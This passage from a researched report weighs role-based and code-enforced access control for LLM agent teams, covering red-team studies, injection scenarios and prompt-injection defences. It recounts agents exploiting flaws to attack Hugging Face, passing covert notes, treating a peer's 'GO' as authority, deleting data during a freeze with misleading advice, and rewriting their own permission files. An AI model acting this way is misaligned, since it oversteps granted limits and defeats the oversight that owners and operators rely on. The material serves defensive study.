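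A MOISE specification could have stated exactly what OpenAI intended, which was that agents on different tasks should have no communication links. A check on messages would still have missed these exchanges, because the agents left their notes in a service for installing software. TuCSoN is better suited to this problem because it uses a single check for both messages and resources. Permission only to fetch approved packages would have made it harder for the agents to leave the early notes.

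But the agents later gained administrator rights over the package service by exploiting previously unknown flaws. A mediation point is software, and it protects a system only while the agents can't take it over. An artifact that checked grants would need to withstand the same kind of attack, from agents that have weeks to search for flaws and can share what they find.

The agents also set up their own organisation, in which some looked for flaws, some searched for credentials, and some coordinated the work. One agent held off running code on Hugging Face's system because it considered this unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took that as authorisation and ran the code.

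Nobody had given these agents what MOISE calls an authority link, though MOISE's software doesn't enforce such links. In the adapted version, a message grants no rights, so "GO" would not have given the agents access to any tool. But by that stage they already had access that no tool check controlled. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which addresses the part of the problem that lies inside the agent.

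The incident also exposes a danger in MOISE's rules. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI concludes that the agents' refusal to give up on apparently impossible tasks helped cause the breach. The January incident at Anthropic also involved a model that could not abort its task. In Hübner's 2013 program, an agent may not leave a mission while the mission's goals are unfinished, so an agent with an impossible goal would be stuck with it. A designer can avoid this with MOISE's choice operator, by letting the agent achieve either "the flag is found" or "a person knows that the flag can't be found".

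In the adapted version, the four mechanisms would have had these effects:

| Case | Communication links | Mission permissions | Role incompatibility | Goal-dependent grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Block the request, unless the agents need the link for other work | Help if the ticket agent cannot start a scheme | None | Block access to other tickets |
| Google's ADK repository | Block the request if each agent has its own identity | Help if only maintainers can start a fix | Reveal that one account holds two positions | Block the request if only maintainers can start a fix |
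| Hijacked teams in Triedman and colleagues' study | None, because the orchestrator needs the link | Help if the orchestrator cannot start a scheme | None | Block the code if the plan is fixed in advance and doesn't include running code |
| Dialogflow CX | None | None | None | None, because the code makes no tool call |
| Replit | Not applicable to a single agent | None | Not applicable to a single agent | Block the deletion during a freeze, or at any time once the databases are separate |
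| Anthropic's tests | Not applicable to a single agent | None, because the agent had permission for the goal | Not applicable to a single agent | Little without a barrier on the network |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Little, because the agents communicated through a shared service | None | None | Hinder the early messages, but fail once agents control the service |

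## What do experiments show when access is tied to roles?

No published study appears to have tested MOISE or JaCaMo as access control for LLM agents. Several groups have tested parts of the idea, mostly in 2026, some by tying tools to roles and others by checking every tool call against a policy outside the model. The more useful studies measure both how often attacks succeed and how much ordinary work the agents still finish, because a system could block every attack by refusing every call, but it would be useless.

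### Roles that exist only in the prompt

Early work on teams of LLM agents counted failures of every kind. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, which classifies 14 ways such teams fail, along with more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven frameworks. According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the failures fall into three groups: poor specification and design, misalignment between agents, and trouble with checking and ending tasks. Under this classification, stopping before checking the work counts as a failure even if no agent exceeded its rights. MAST is therefore more useful for making a team reliable than for judging whether an attacker could make an agent act outside its role.

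Newer tests deliberately attack the agents. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) paired each of 100 ordinary requests with five injected instructions, for 500 attacks per model. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when agents chose each step as they went, and 79.05% of the time when they wrote a plan first. In the step-by-step mode, attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers think capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions well. Writing a plan first evidently helps a little, but a plan in the model's own context can't block a tool call.

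The most direct comparison of written and enforced roles comes from Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They all work for Skilder, the company whose product they tested. They tested six models, from the small Ministral 3 14B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 13 scenarios from customer support, billing, fraud and administration. They ran ten of the scenarios 10 times per model, or 60 times per scenario in each setup.

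In one scenario, a user asks for ordinary support, then demands that the agent delete some user accounts, claiming a manager has approved it verbally.

| Setup | Refused or escalated safely | Deleted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 35 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| A coordinator and four specialist agents | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| The same team without the administration specialist | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
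| Skilder's enforced roles | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Dividing the work between specialists helped a great deal. But the coordinator still passed the request to the administration specialist in 30 of the 60 runs, and the outcome then depended only on whether that specialist refused. Removing the specialist from the team worked as well as Skilder did. In MOISE's terms, the owner could get this result by removing a communication link, if software enforced the removal.

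The results also depend on the model. In another scenario, a security manager asks in businesslike language for a fraud check, an email to the suspect and an export of the suspect's personal data. A single agent with every tool handled the request properly in 12 of 60 runs, and 10 of those 12 used Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody had told the agent that the email and the export broke company rules, so the test is a little unfair to the other models. It still shows that an owner who relies on a model's judgement would have to retest whenever the model changes.

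### Roles that code enforces

A Skilder agent connects to a single server and at first sees only a short list of roles. When it "learns" a role, the server sends it the role's instructions and unlocks the role's tools. The server refuses calls to any other tool. The agent chooses which roles to learn, but only from a list that the owner fixes before the session starts, much like the allow-list in ServiceNow's role masking. An injected instruction could still make the agent learn another role on the list.

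Agents keep the tools from their earlier roles. An agent that moves from billing to fraud halfway through a conversation ends up with both sets. If access depended on its goals instead, the agent would lose the billing tools once the billing goal closed.

Skilder can also limit a tool's arguments. In one scenario, a user demands an immediate $1,200 refund from a support agent whose limit is $500. The agent should escalate the request without paying anything. The single agent with every tool paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. Under Skilder, no refund above $500 went through, but this is weak evidence that the limit works, because the agent tried to exceed it in only one of the 60 runs. In nine other runs, the agent paid a partial refund of $500 that nobody had requested, which the limit allowed. The specialist team, which had no limit in code, handled the request correctly in 57 runs, compared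 with 48 under Skilder.

The test closest to a MOISE scheme concerns the order of steps. After a service outage, company policy requires the agent to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a service credit before it may pay a refund. Stettler and colleagues tested the agent with and without a code check that blocks the refund until the earlier steps are done.

| Setup | Refunds paid too early | Runs completed correctly |
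|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Specialist team | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder's roles, no order check | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| One agent with every tool, plus the order check | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder's roles, plus the order check | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

With the check in place, early refunds stopped whether or not the agent had roles. The difference between 27 and 24 correct runs could easily be chance, but there is no sign that roles added anything once code enforced the order. These results support using MOISE's sequence operator, as long as a mediation point applies it to tool calls, but give less support to the idea that most of the protection comes from roles.

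Agents completed less ordinary work when roles were enforced. Across four routine scenarios, Skilder's agents completed 198 of 240 runs, compared with 211 for the specialist team and 229 for the single agent. Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 accounted for most of the shortfall, because they often failed to learn a role before trying to work. Without those two models, Skilder completed 157 of 160 runs, almost level with the single agent's 159. In three runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook its role's legitimate instructions for a prompt injection, which was a reasonable suspicion because they arrived as the result of a tool call.

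Roles save tokens when the tool list is large. With 225 tools, one customer lookup used 9,084 tokens under Skilder and 51,330 when the model received the whole list. With 30 tools, both approaches used about the same number of tokens. These figures come from single runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The experiment used a simulated version of Skilder's permission system, and the business tools returned prepared answers. Stettler and colleagues also reran the account-deletion and refund scenarios after restricting Skilder's agents to the support role and changing how they scored the results. They disclose this, and the new scoring is sensible, but a vendor's test would be more convincing if its rules had stayed fixed.

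A smaller study, *Queen-Bee Agents* (Zhang and Liaotian, 2026), separates assigning roles from enforcing them. In its system, a "queen" gives each worker a role, a department and a list of permitted tools, and a policy engine checks each call. With the engine on, the system blocked every forbidden request for financial data or for another organisation's data. With it off, the workers kept their roles, but the system blocked none of these requests, the same result as for a single agent with broad access.

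This supports the case for a check in code, but it is weak evidence about LLMs. Zhang and Liaotian name no model, and their main configuration averaged 2.6 milliseconds per task, which is far too short for a call to an LLM. The 96.4% success rate they report for it also doesn't correspond to any whole number of their 59 tasks.

### SEAgent: following a request back to its source

Ji and colleagues begin with a formal definition of privilege escalation. Let q be a user's request, and let T(q) be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action τ that is not in that set:

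τ ∉ T(q)

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their arguments. Under this definition, an agent can escalate while using a right it holds. The shop's refund agent escalates when it pays someone who never bought anything. Strictly speaking, an agent also escalates when it looks up one more order than it needs.

The definition is exact, but nobody can compute T(q) in advance, so Ji and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies it. A designer who writes grants for a MOISE goal is in effect estimating T(q) by hand for a class of requests.

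Ji and colleagues derive five routes to escalation from their model:

- A malicious user puts the instruction in the request itself.
- A tool returns text with a hidden instruction, such as a web page.
- Someone plants the instruction in a database that the agent searches for background information.
- Another agent sends the instruction in a message, which makes the recipient a confused deputy.
- An untrusted agent from a third party misuses its own tools.

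The SEAgent defence uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every agent and no agent can change it. During a request, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases. It labels each one, for example as trusted or unverified, and blocks any path that a rule forbids. One rule forbids a path from an unverified agent to any tool above low sensitivity, however many other agents it passes through.

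A MOISE communication link cannot express that rule because it covers only a sender and a recipient. In Ji and colleagues' demonstration, a web search agent from an outside supplier has a hidden instruction to ask the smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and allowed to open the door, so without SEAgent it complies. SEAgent blocks the request because it can be traced back to the search agent.

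SEAgent stopped every attack in two standard collections of prompt injections. However, its rules are prohibitions, and it allows any action that matches no rule, so a new kind of attack would pass until somebody wrote a rule for it. NPL, the language used to enforce MOISE's norms, has the same default.

Ji and colleagues tested ordinary work on a different benchmark from the attacks, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would have blocked in the attack collections. Agents with SEAgent chose the right call in 68% to 75% of cases, depending on how many tools the task needed, compared with 63% to 79% without it. There were only two false alarms, both after an agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these false alarms but also let through any instruction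 a visitor had added to an article.

Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent with a team of nine agents arranging travel and a team of five handling mortgages, giving each team 30 tasks. The share of goals achieved rose from 72% to 74% for travel and from 52% to 63% for mortgages, and the teams used at least 30% fewer tokens. These gains came from how SEAgent manages memory, because the researchers had switched its policies off for this benchmark, where the tools were simulated. Whether its rules would interfere with a team's legitimate work remains untested.

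### Policies for individual tool calls

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system in which each permission combines a set of resources with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Before each call, the software works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the agent has. It allows the call only if none remain.

Sharma and Grossman tried this with agents running on GPT-5.4-mini that used a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. It needed a separate permission to book one particular flight, and another to see the credit card. The same permissions worked when an agent used a web browser, because the software covered the parts of each page that the agent wasn't permitted to see.

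This demonstrates that the mechanism works, but Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and report no rates of attack success or task completion. They also acknowledge two limits that would matter to the shop. AC4A has no simple way to permit only payments below a certain amount. Its permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent with permission to move one appointment could later delete another on the same day. Tying the permission to a MOISE goal would give it a natural end point.

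Somebody still has to write the permissions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give that job to an LLM, which drafts a policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. The policy lists permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary code blocks everything else. Since hostile text could mislead the LLM that revises the policy, a logic solver compares each new version with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

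A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any policy change that would allow a new call needs approval. Under this rule, the orchestrators that Triedman and colleagues attacked could still change their plans after reading untrusted material, but they could not give themselves new rights. Only 6% of policy changes in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval, which seems manageable for a person. In their main tests, they approved all of these changes automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the changes instead, no attack succeeded.

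The newest of these systems, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), revives Hardy's capabilities and has close counterparts to several parts of MOISE. For each call, the agent must obtain a signed, short-lived ticket for one action on one resource. A policy can require the agent to hold certain other tickets first, and can forbid it from holding two particular kinds together. An agent may pass a ticket on, but the recipient can use it only for the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime can be reduced but not increased.

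AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. If a document contains an instruction to send money to an account that appears nowhere in the user's request or other trusted data, AgentCap blocks the payment, but it allows payments to someone the user named. This is more selective than the rule that David C relayed, under which an agent that had read a stranger's text would lose all its other privileges.

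Two of these checks are weaker than they look, with limits similar to MOISE's. A policy can require the agent to have a ticket for checking the balance before it sends money, but the ticket proves only that the agent was allowed to check, not that there was enough in the account. AgentCap also breaks a ban on combining three kinds of ticket into bans on each pair, so it can't forbid the three together while allowing any two. Its policies can also contradict themselves without anyone noticing. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policy analyser found that one of their own policies made deleting a customer impossible because its rules required and excluded the same rights.

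Three of the systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat, with 949 attacks in its current version.

| Study | System | Who wrote the policy | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent, GPT-4o | An LLM, for each request | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Ji and colleagues | SEAgent | The researchers, as general rules | 39.1% | 0% |
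| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentCap, GPT-4o | The researchers, for each area of work | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | The researchers, for each area of work | 33.2% | 0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Shi and colleagues left out two of the travel attacks, which they considered unrealistic. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put these back and ran Progent themselves, its attack success rate was about the same as AgentCap's with GPT-4o. Progent's agents finished 60% of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 75% for AgentCap's. The test gave AgentCap an advantage, because the researchers wrote its policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while Progent's LLM had to work from one request at a time.

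When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks that agents finished by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. Its checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were only meant to make the model write something misleading, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others used arguments or sources that the policy did not protect.

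### Experiments with organisational models

*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is the only experimental work here that uses MOISE itself. It applies MOISE+ roles to agents that learn by trial and error. It includes the model's roles, missions, permissions and obligations but leaves out communication links and role compatibility, so it cannot show whether either of those restrains agents. Its agents also differ from LLM agents because a formal model defines their possible actions in advance, whereas an LLM agent with a shell can write a new program. The framework is evidence that a designer can attach MOISE+ roles to constraints on behaviour, but it doesn't show how well those constraints would hold against a hostile email.

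Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested an enforced institution on actual LLMs, though the problem was collusion rather than access. Two LLM agents played competing firms that repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. Earlier research had found that such firms learn to divide the market between them without being told to. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and an institution enforced by software.

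The institution consists of a public document and two programs. The document lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence required to move it between them, the penalties, and how a firm can return to good standing. One program checks the market's results for signs of collusion, and the other applies the penalties and keeps a permanent log. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with the institution. The written ban did not reliably improve results.

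This is good evidence that enforced rules can work on LLM agents where the same kind of rule in a prompt does not. But the institution never blocks a firm's decision, so in MOISE's terms this is enforcement by sanction. Penalties can influence these agents because the agents are trying to make a profit. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, argues that the aim should be to make obeying the rules an agent's best option. That approach has the same weakness against prompt injection as MOISE's sanctions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the change partly to the public information the firms received about the rules, and the comparison of the three conditions doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the penalties.

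### Weaknesses that the studies share

The tests are small. If an agent breaks a rule in none of 60 independent runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). Skilder's 60 runs repeat one scenario on six models, so they are even weaker evidence about other situations. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used many more attacks but ran each condition only once.

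Most of the attacks were also fixed in advance by people who did not know which defence would be used. A real attacker would study the defence first. Ji and colleagues studied CaMeL and designed an attack for it. CaMeL is an earlier defence that chooses the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to let their daughter in and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds a line to the message to replace the daughter's ID with the attacker's own. The agent makes the planned calls in the planned order, and the attacker gets access.

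A MOISE scheme that fixed only the order of steps would fail the same way. AgentCap's check on the source of an argument should stop the attacker, but it would block the daughter too if her ID also appeared only in the message.

Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at Progent itself, including an instruction to the LLM that revises the policy, telling it to allow every tool. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave such attacks for future work.

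The researchers who built a defence usually wrote its policies too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze their policies before the tests, so they could not adjust them to the results, but a company has to write its policies before it knows what its users will ask for. Sharma and Grossman consider this kind of work AC4A's greatest practical weakness. Someone must describe which resources each call or web page element touches, keep the description up to date, and avoid mistakes that block legitimate work or let forbidden calls through.

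There is least evidence about teams. Shi and colleagues used Progent to protect a team of one coordinator and six specialists, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But they applied one policy to the whole team because all the agents worked for the same user, so the experiment provides little evidence about giving the banking agent and the travel agent different rights. The agents in Skilder's specialist team had different tools, but the attacks came directly from the user. In the ServiceNow and Google flaws, a request passed from a weak agent to a powerful one. The evidence on such requests consists of Ji and colleagues' smart lock and nine scripted attempts to misuse delegated rights, all of which AgentCap refused.

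## Are roles the right unit of permission for LLM agents?

The experiments support checks in code more clearly than they support roles. An owner could check every tool call and organise the permissions by task, ticket or data origin instead of by role. Some objections to roles apply to any fixed set of permissions, while others concern MOISE's duties and the way a MOISE organisation can change itself.

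### Open-ended tasks

A role suits a worker whose job stays much the same. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an LLM has no such job. A security engineer can read an ordinary program's code to see which permissions it needs, but an LLM "represents all possible programs at once", because one model can perform many different functions. The only person available to set policy may be a user who knows nothing about security.

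A role that covers all of an agent's tasks therefore grants more permissions than any one of them needs. Suppose the online shop has an "office assistant" agent that answers mail on Monday, corrects the catalogue on Tuesday and pays suppliers on Wednesday. If one role covers all three jobs, an instruction hidden in Monday's mail can get the agent to use the payment tool.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how broad such roles can be. The test uses a fictional company with six departments and 600 written tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 scores 31. The engineering role scores 26, and even the narrowest role, legal and compliance, scores 16.

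The best reply is to let the role set an upper limit and let the task narrow it, as Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*:

allowed calls = calls the role permits ∩ calls the task needs

In their example, a planning model writes a step for extracting customer feedback and assigns it to an agent in the role of DataReader, with tools for reading and summarising files. Software then compares the step with a fixed list of the role's permissions. If the plan mistakenly includes a tool for sending messages, the software refuses it, because no DataReader may send messages. The planner also chooses the role, which is the weak point. In MOISE, the role would come from the organisation's records, which a deceived planner couldn't change just by writing a different plan.

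Noyan tested a similar combination on 100 of the tasks. Each department had a fixed role limit. A small language model, trained on the other 500 tasks, read each task's description and predicted the permissions it needed.

| Setup | Risk score removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit only | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Task classifier only | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
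| Both | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The role limit looks almost useless in this test, where every task was legitimate. Adding it to the classifier changed the result for only two tasks, and both times it removed a permission that the task needed. But Noyan accepts that an attacker who could influence the task description might make the classifier grant too much. The role limit would still apply then, which is a good reason to keep it, although a limit of 26 points out of 31 doesn't protect much.

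The narrowing also interrupts a lot of ordinary work. Noyan decided in advance that a deployable system should withhold a needed permission from fewer than 10% of tasks, but no setting met both that standard and a second one for precision. In a separate comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission from only 11 tasks but gave 42 tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23 for the small model.

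Wide roles also make separation-of-duty rules block tasks unnecessarily. One of Noyan's rules removes internet access from any agent that can read uploaded files, since that combination could leak data. Every department's role includes the right to read uploaded files. When Noyan applied the rule to whole roles, it blocked 28 of the 90 data analysis tasks, none of which needed to read an uploaded file. Applying the rule only to the rights in use would have allowed them.

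MOISE's goals can narrow a role without a classifier if somebody has written a scheme for the work. Writing one is realistic for the software team, because most bug fixes go through the same four steps, but not for a general assistant, which may get requests that nobody foresaw. The objection is therefore strong against using roles alone for general assistants and much weaker for teams that do recurring work.

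Both also have difficulty when an agent's task changes. After an agent has commented on issue 745 in GitLab, the user might ask it to summarise the issue. The agent needs different permissions for this, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that it may already have untrusted text in its context. Clearing the context first is safe but discards useful information. Closing a MOISE goal removes the agent's old tools but not the text in its context, so an agent deceived during one mission could misuse the tools of the next. The owner could avoid this by starting a new agent for each mission, much as Noyan suggests creating an agent for a single task and removing it afterwards.

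### Writing and maintaining the rules

Someone has to write all these permissions and keep them up to date, which is already a problem with ordinary role-based access control (RBAC). Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) explain in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that plain roles are poorly suited to changing facts such as the time of day. A large organisation may create a separate role for each combination of circumstances and end up with thousands, a problem called "role explosion".

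With n yes-or-no attributes, an organisation could need up to 2ⁿ roles, which is 1,024 roles for 10 attributes. Suppose four attributes rarely change and six change often. If the organisation builds roles from the first four and writes rules for the other six, it needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. In one version of this design, rules can only reduce the rights that a role gives, so an auditor can find the most an employee could ever do by looking at their roles.

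The grant rule for MOISE has the same structure. If the software team relied on roles alone, it would need a separate coder role for each issue, and 300 open issues with four jobs each would require 1,200 roles. If the grant includes the issue number as a condition, four roles are enough. The specification still grows with each new kind of work, which needs its own goals, missions, norms and grants, and somebody has to revise the grants whenever a tool changes.

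An LLM could draft the rules, but its mistakes tend to be hard to notice. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate 372 written policies into Rego, a language for authorisation rules. They counted a translation as correct only if it compiled, passed a style check, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. With a single prompt, 15.3% were correct. This rose to 50.3% with a pipeline that extracted who may do what, compared the terms with the company's own list and tested the code.

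Some of the failures were harmless, since a rule that works but breaks the style check also counts as wrong. Errors that widen access matter more, such as turning a right for "the assigned nurse" into a right for every nurse. When a policy depended on who owned a record, the single prompt produced the ownership condition only 40% of the time, while the pipeline always did. In the software team, a similar error would drop the condition that the reviewer did not write the fix.

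*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives another example of this kind of error. Asked to let developers read project files, an LLM might grant access to everything whose name starts with "project-" instead of only the contents of "project-data". According to the paper, handwritten policies are also hard to verify, so going back to human authors wouldn't remove the problem.

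A model can also infer rules from records of past access. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), an LLM did this for two settings, general IT and financial services, each with nine true rules. It recovered five to nine of them exactly or nearly, depending on the run. The rules wrongly allowed at most 0.8% of the forbidden requests held back for testing. In one run, the only such error came from a rule that was too broad, because nothing in the log distinguished it from the true rule. This method needs an access log, which a new team doesn't have, and an old log may include years of access that people never needed.

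Writing the rules takes work, which is a good reason not to build a MOISE organisation for a small or short-lived team. The effort seems worthwhile for a team that moves money or releases software every day, with an LLM writing the first draft of the rules. A person would still need to review the conditions and test the system with requests it should refuse. A solver like the one in Progent could also flag any revision that adds rights.

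### Duties that encourage overreach

Least privilege requires an agent to stop at the limit of its rights, but an obligation gives it a reason to continue. If the deployer must release a fix by 5 p.m. and its deployment tool has stopped working, the deployer has a motive to look for another way into the system. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this when they attacked Hugging Face to find answers to tasks they couldn't solve.

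Agents can also exceed their authority during routine work. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to complete tasks without using authority it didn't need. On tasks kept out of training, the rate of excess-authority events fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the rate of safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. They conclude that such training is a useful extra layer but cannot replace permission gates and sandboxes.

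The main argument for keeping obligations is that they identify who must answer for a failure. If three agents are permitted to check a refund claim and none does, none of them has broken a rule. If the records clerk was obliged to check it, the owner knows to question the clerk first.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, describe how an agent could be held to account. The agent first gives an account of its conduct. The person or agent it answers to then questions it, reaches a judgement and may demand a remedy, which can be a better rule instead of a penalty.

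In their fictional earthquake scenario, a robot delivers supplies late because it met an obstacle missing from its map. When the operator asks why it didn't request a new map, the robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly more often. Several drones later stop working, and a supervisor traces the failures to the operator, who hadn't consulted a technician. The process is useful here because it finds faults in the rules and in a person's decision as well as in the machines.

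JaCaMo already has a version of this. Cranefield and Oren describe how Baldoni and colleagues extended the platform with agreements about who must account to whom for which task. Baldoni and colleagues also proposed that an agent should be accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and that it may state what resources a goal requires. The organisation may then provide or refuse them.

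This gives an agent a legitimate way to ask for a tool before starting work. But under the same proposal, an agent that asks for too little and accepts an impossible goal is held responsible for the failure, so asking for too much is safer. The owner should compare each request with the goal's grants and never add a tool automatically.

Accountability can even increase the pressure to overreach. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to prioritise the goals it is accountable for and spend more resources on them to avoid sanctions. For an LLM agent, those resources could include access it was never meant to have. The agent's account of what happened may also be wrong, as the Replit agent's advice about restoring data was, so the records kept at the mediation point are better evidence.

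Hübner and colleagues' 2005 middleware for MOISE partly solved this problem. An agent could declare a goal impossible, and it could finish a mission once every goal was either satisfied or declared impossible. Hübner's 2013 program requires every goal to be satisfied. A designer who uses obligations with LLM agents should restore the earlier option and have a person review each declaration. With that change, obligations are worth keeping for work that somebody has to do, such as checking claims, but they should never give an agent extra tools.

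### Permitted agents and poisoned text

Roles and goals determine which agent may act and when, but they don't track where the agent's information came from. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. Access control governs only whether the agent may have the key, but the owner also needs a rule that the key may be sent only to that server.

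Fixing the order of steps in advance doesn't close this gap, as Ji and colleagues' attack on CaMeL showed.

Attribute-based rules, capability tokens and information-flow control offer different ways to deal with poisoned text. Suppose Anna has returned a £40 kettle, order 1182, and the shop's staff have opened a complaint about it. The refund agent has the right role and an enabled goal, and its grant limits the order and the amount but not the bank account. The agent reads the courier's note, in which an attacker has hidden a line giving a different account for the refund. It then calls the refund tool with the correct order and amount but the attacker's account, and the grant rule allows the call.

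Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request from facts about the caller, the resource and the circumstances. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a bank admits tellers between 7:30 a.m. and 5 p.m., and admits supervisors and auditors in the same hours if they also have management authorisation. A rule for the shop might be:

```
allow refund(order, amount, account) if
    caller.role = refund_clerk and
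    order.status = returned and
    amount <= order.paid and
    account = order.paid_from
```

The last line stops the attack, because the order record contains Anna's own account. A MOISE grant could include the same condition, so ABAC can supplement a role-based system as well as replace one. But each condition needs a trustworthy record to test against. If Anna has closed her old account and emails the shop a new number, the rule will block her as well as the attacker. ABAC without roles is also hard to audit. Kuhn and colleagues warn that to find out everything one employee may do, an auditor may have to run a large set of rules in the same order the system applies them.

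A capability token carries the authority itself, like the tickets Hardy recommended. When the staff open Anna's complaint, the payment service could issue a token, valid until midnight, for one refund of up to £40 on order 1182 to the account that paid for it. When the refund agent presents the token, the money goes to Anna whatever the courier's note contains, because the agent doesn't supply the account number.

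This works only if the agent doesn't choose what goes into the token. If the refund agent had requested the token after reading the note, it could have asked for one that paid the attacker's account. Noyan observes that classical capability systems trust a program to look after its own tokens and to reduce their rights before passing them on. An LLM agent can't be trusted to do this, so software outside it has to decide what each token covers. An agent that holds tokens for 50 refunds might also use the wrong one, though each token could pay only a customer already due a refund.

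Information-flow control labels data by its origin and restricts where it may go. It addresses poisoned text most directly. CaMeL does this with a program that a model writes from the trusted request alone. For Anna's refund, the program might be:

```
order = find_order(1182)
note = read_courier_note(order)
refund(order, order.paid, order.paid_from)
send_email(order.customer, summarise(note))
```

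A special interpreter runs the program and prevents untrusted data from changing its course. The hidden line can't redirect the money, because the account number comes from the order record. If the program had taken the number from the note, the number would have carried an "untrusted" label, and a rule could have blocked the payment. But the note does influence the email, so the shop would need another rule to stop the attacker from sending Anna a phishing link in the shop's name.

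This makes the system less flexible. If the program reads in the note that the kettle arrived in pieces, it can't add a step to ask Anna for a photograph. ACE, a related design, also plans from trusted input, then checks that the plan's data flows are permitted before running it in isolation. FIDES lets the agent choose each step as it goes, as agents usually do, and tracks the labels throughout.

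Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such labels are difficult to maintain once an LLM handles the data. In ordinary code, software can work out which inputs affected an output. With an LLM, the only safe assumption is that every input affected it:

labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ … ∪ labels(input n)

If the refund agent reads the order record and the courier's note together, the account number it writes is labelled untrusted, even if it copied the number correctly from the record. The rule would then block Anna's legitimate refund. After enough steps, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. This problem is known as label explosion.

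The objection is right that roles can't stop an agent from acting on poisoned text. That is a reason to add one of these mechanisms rather than to abandon roles, because none of them specifies who should check Anna's claim or what happens if nobody does. For a payment like hers, the simplest addition is probably a token that fixes the account. Information-flow control is more useful when the agent works with text from many sources and the owner can't fix the important arguments in advance.

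### Agents that rewrite their own organisation

A permission system offers little protection if the agents can change it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands that could run automatically. An injected instruction could therefore make it add a malicious command to the list. They recommend preventing the agent from modifying such files and requiring a person's approval for any change.

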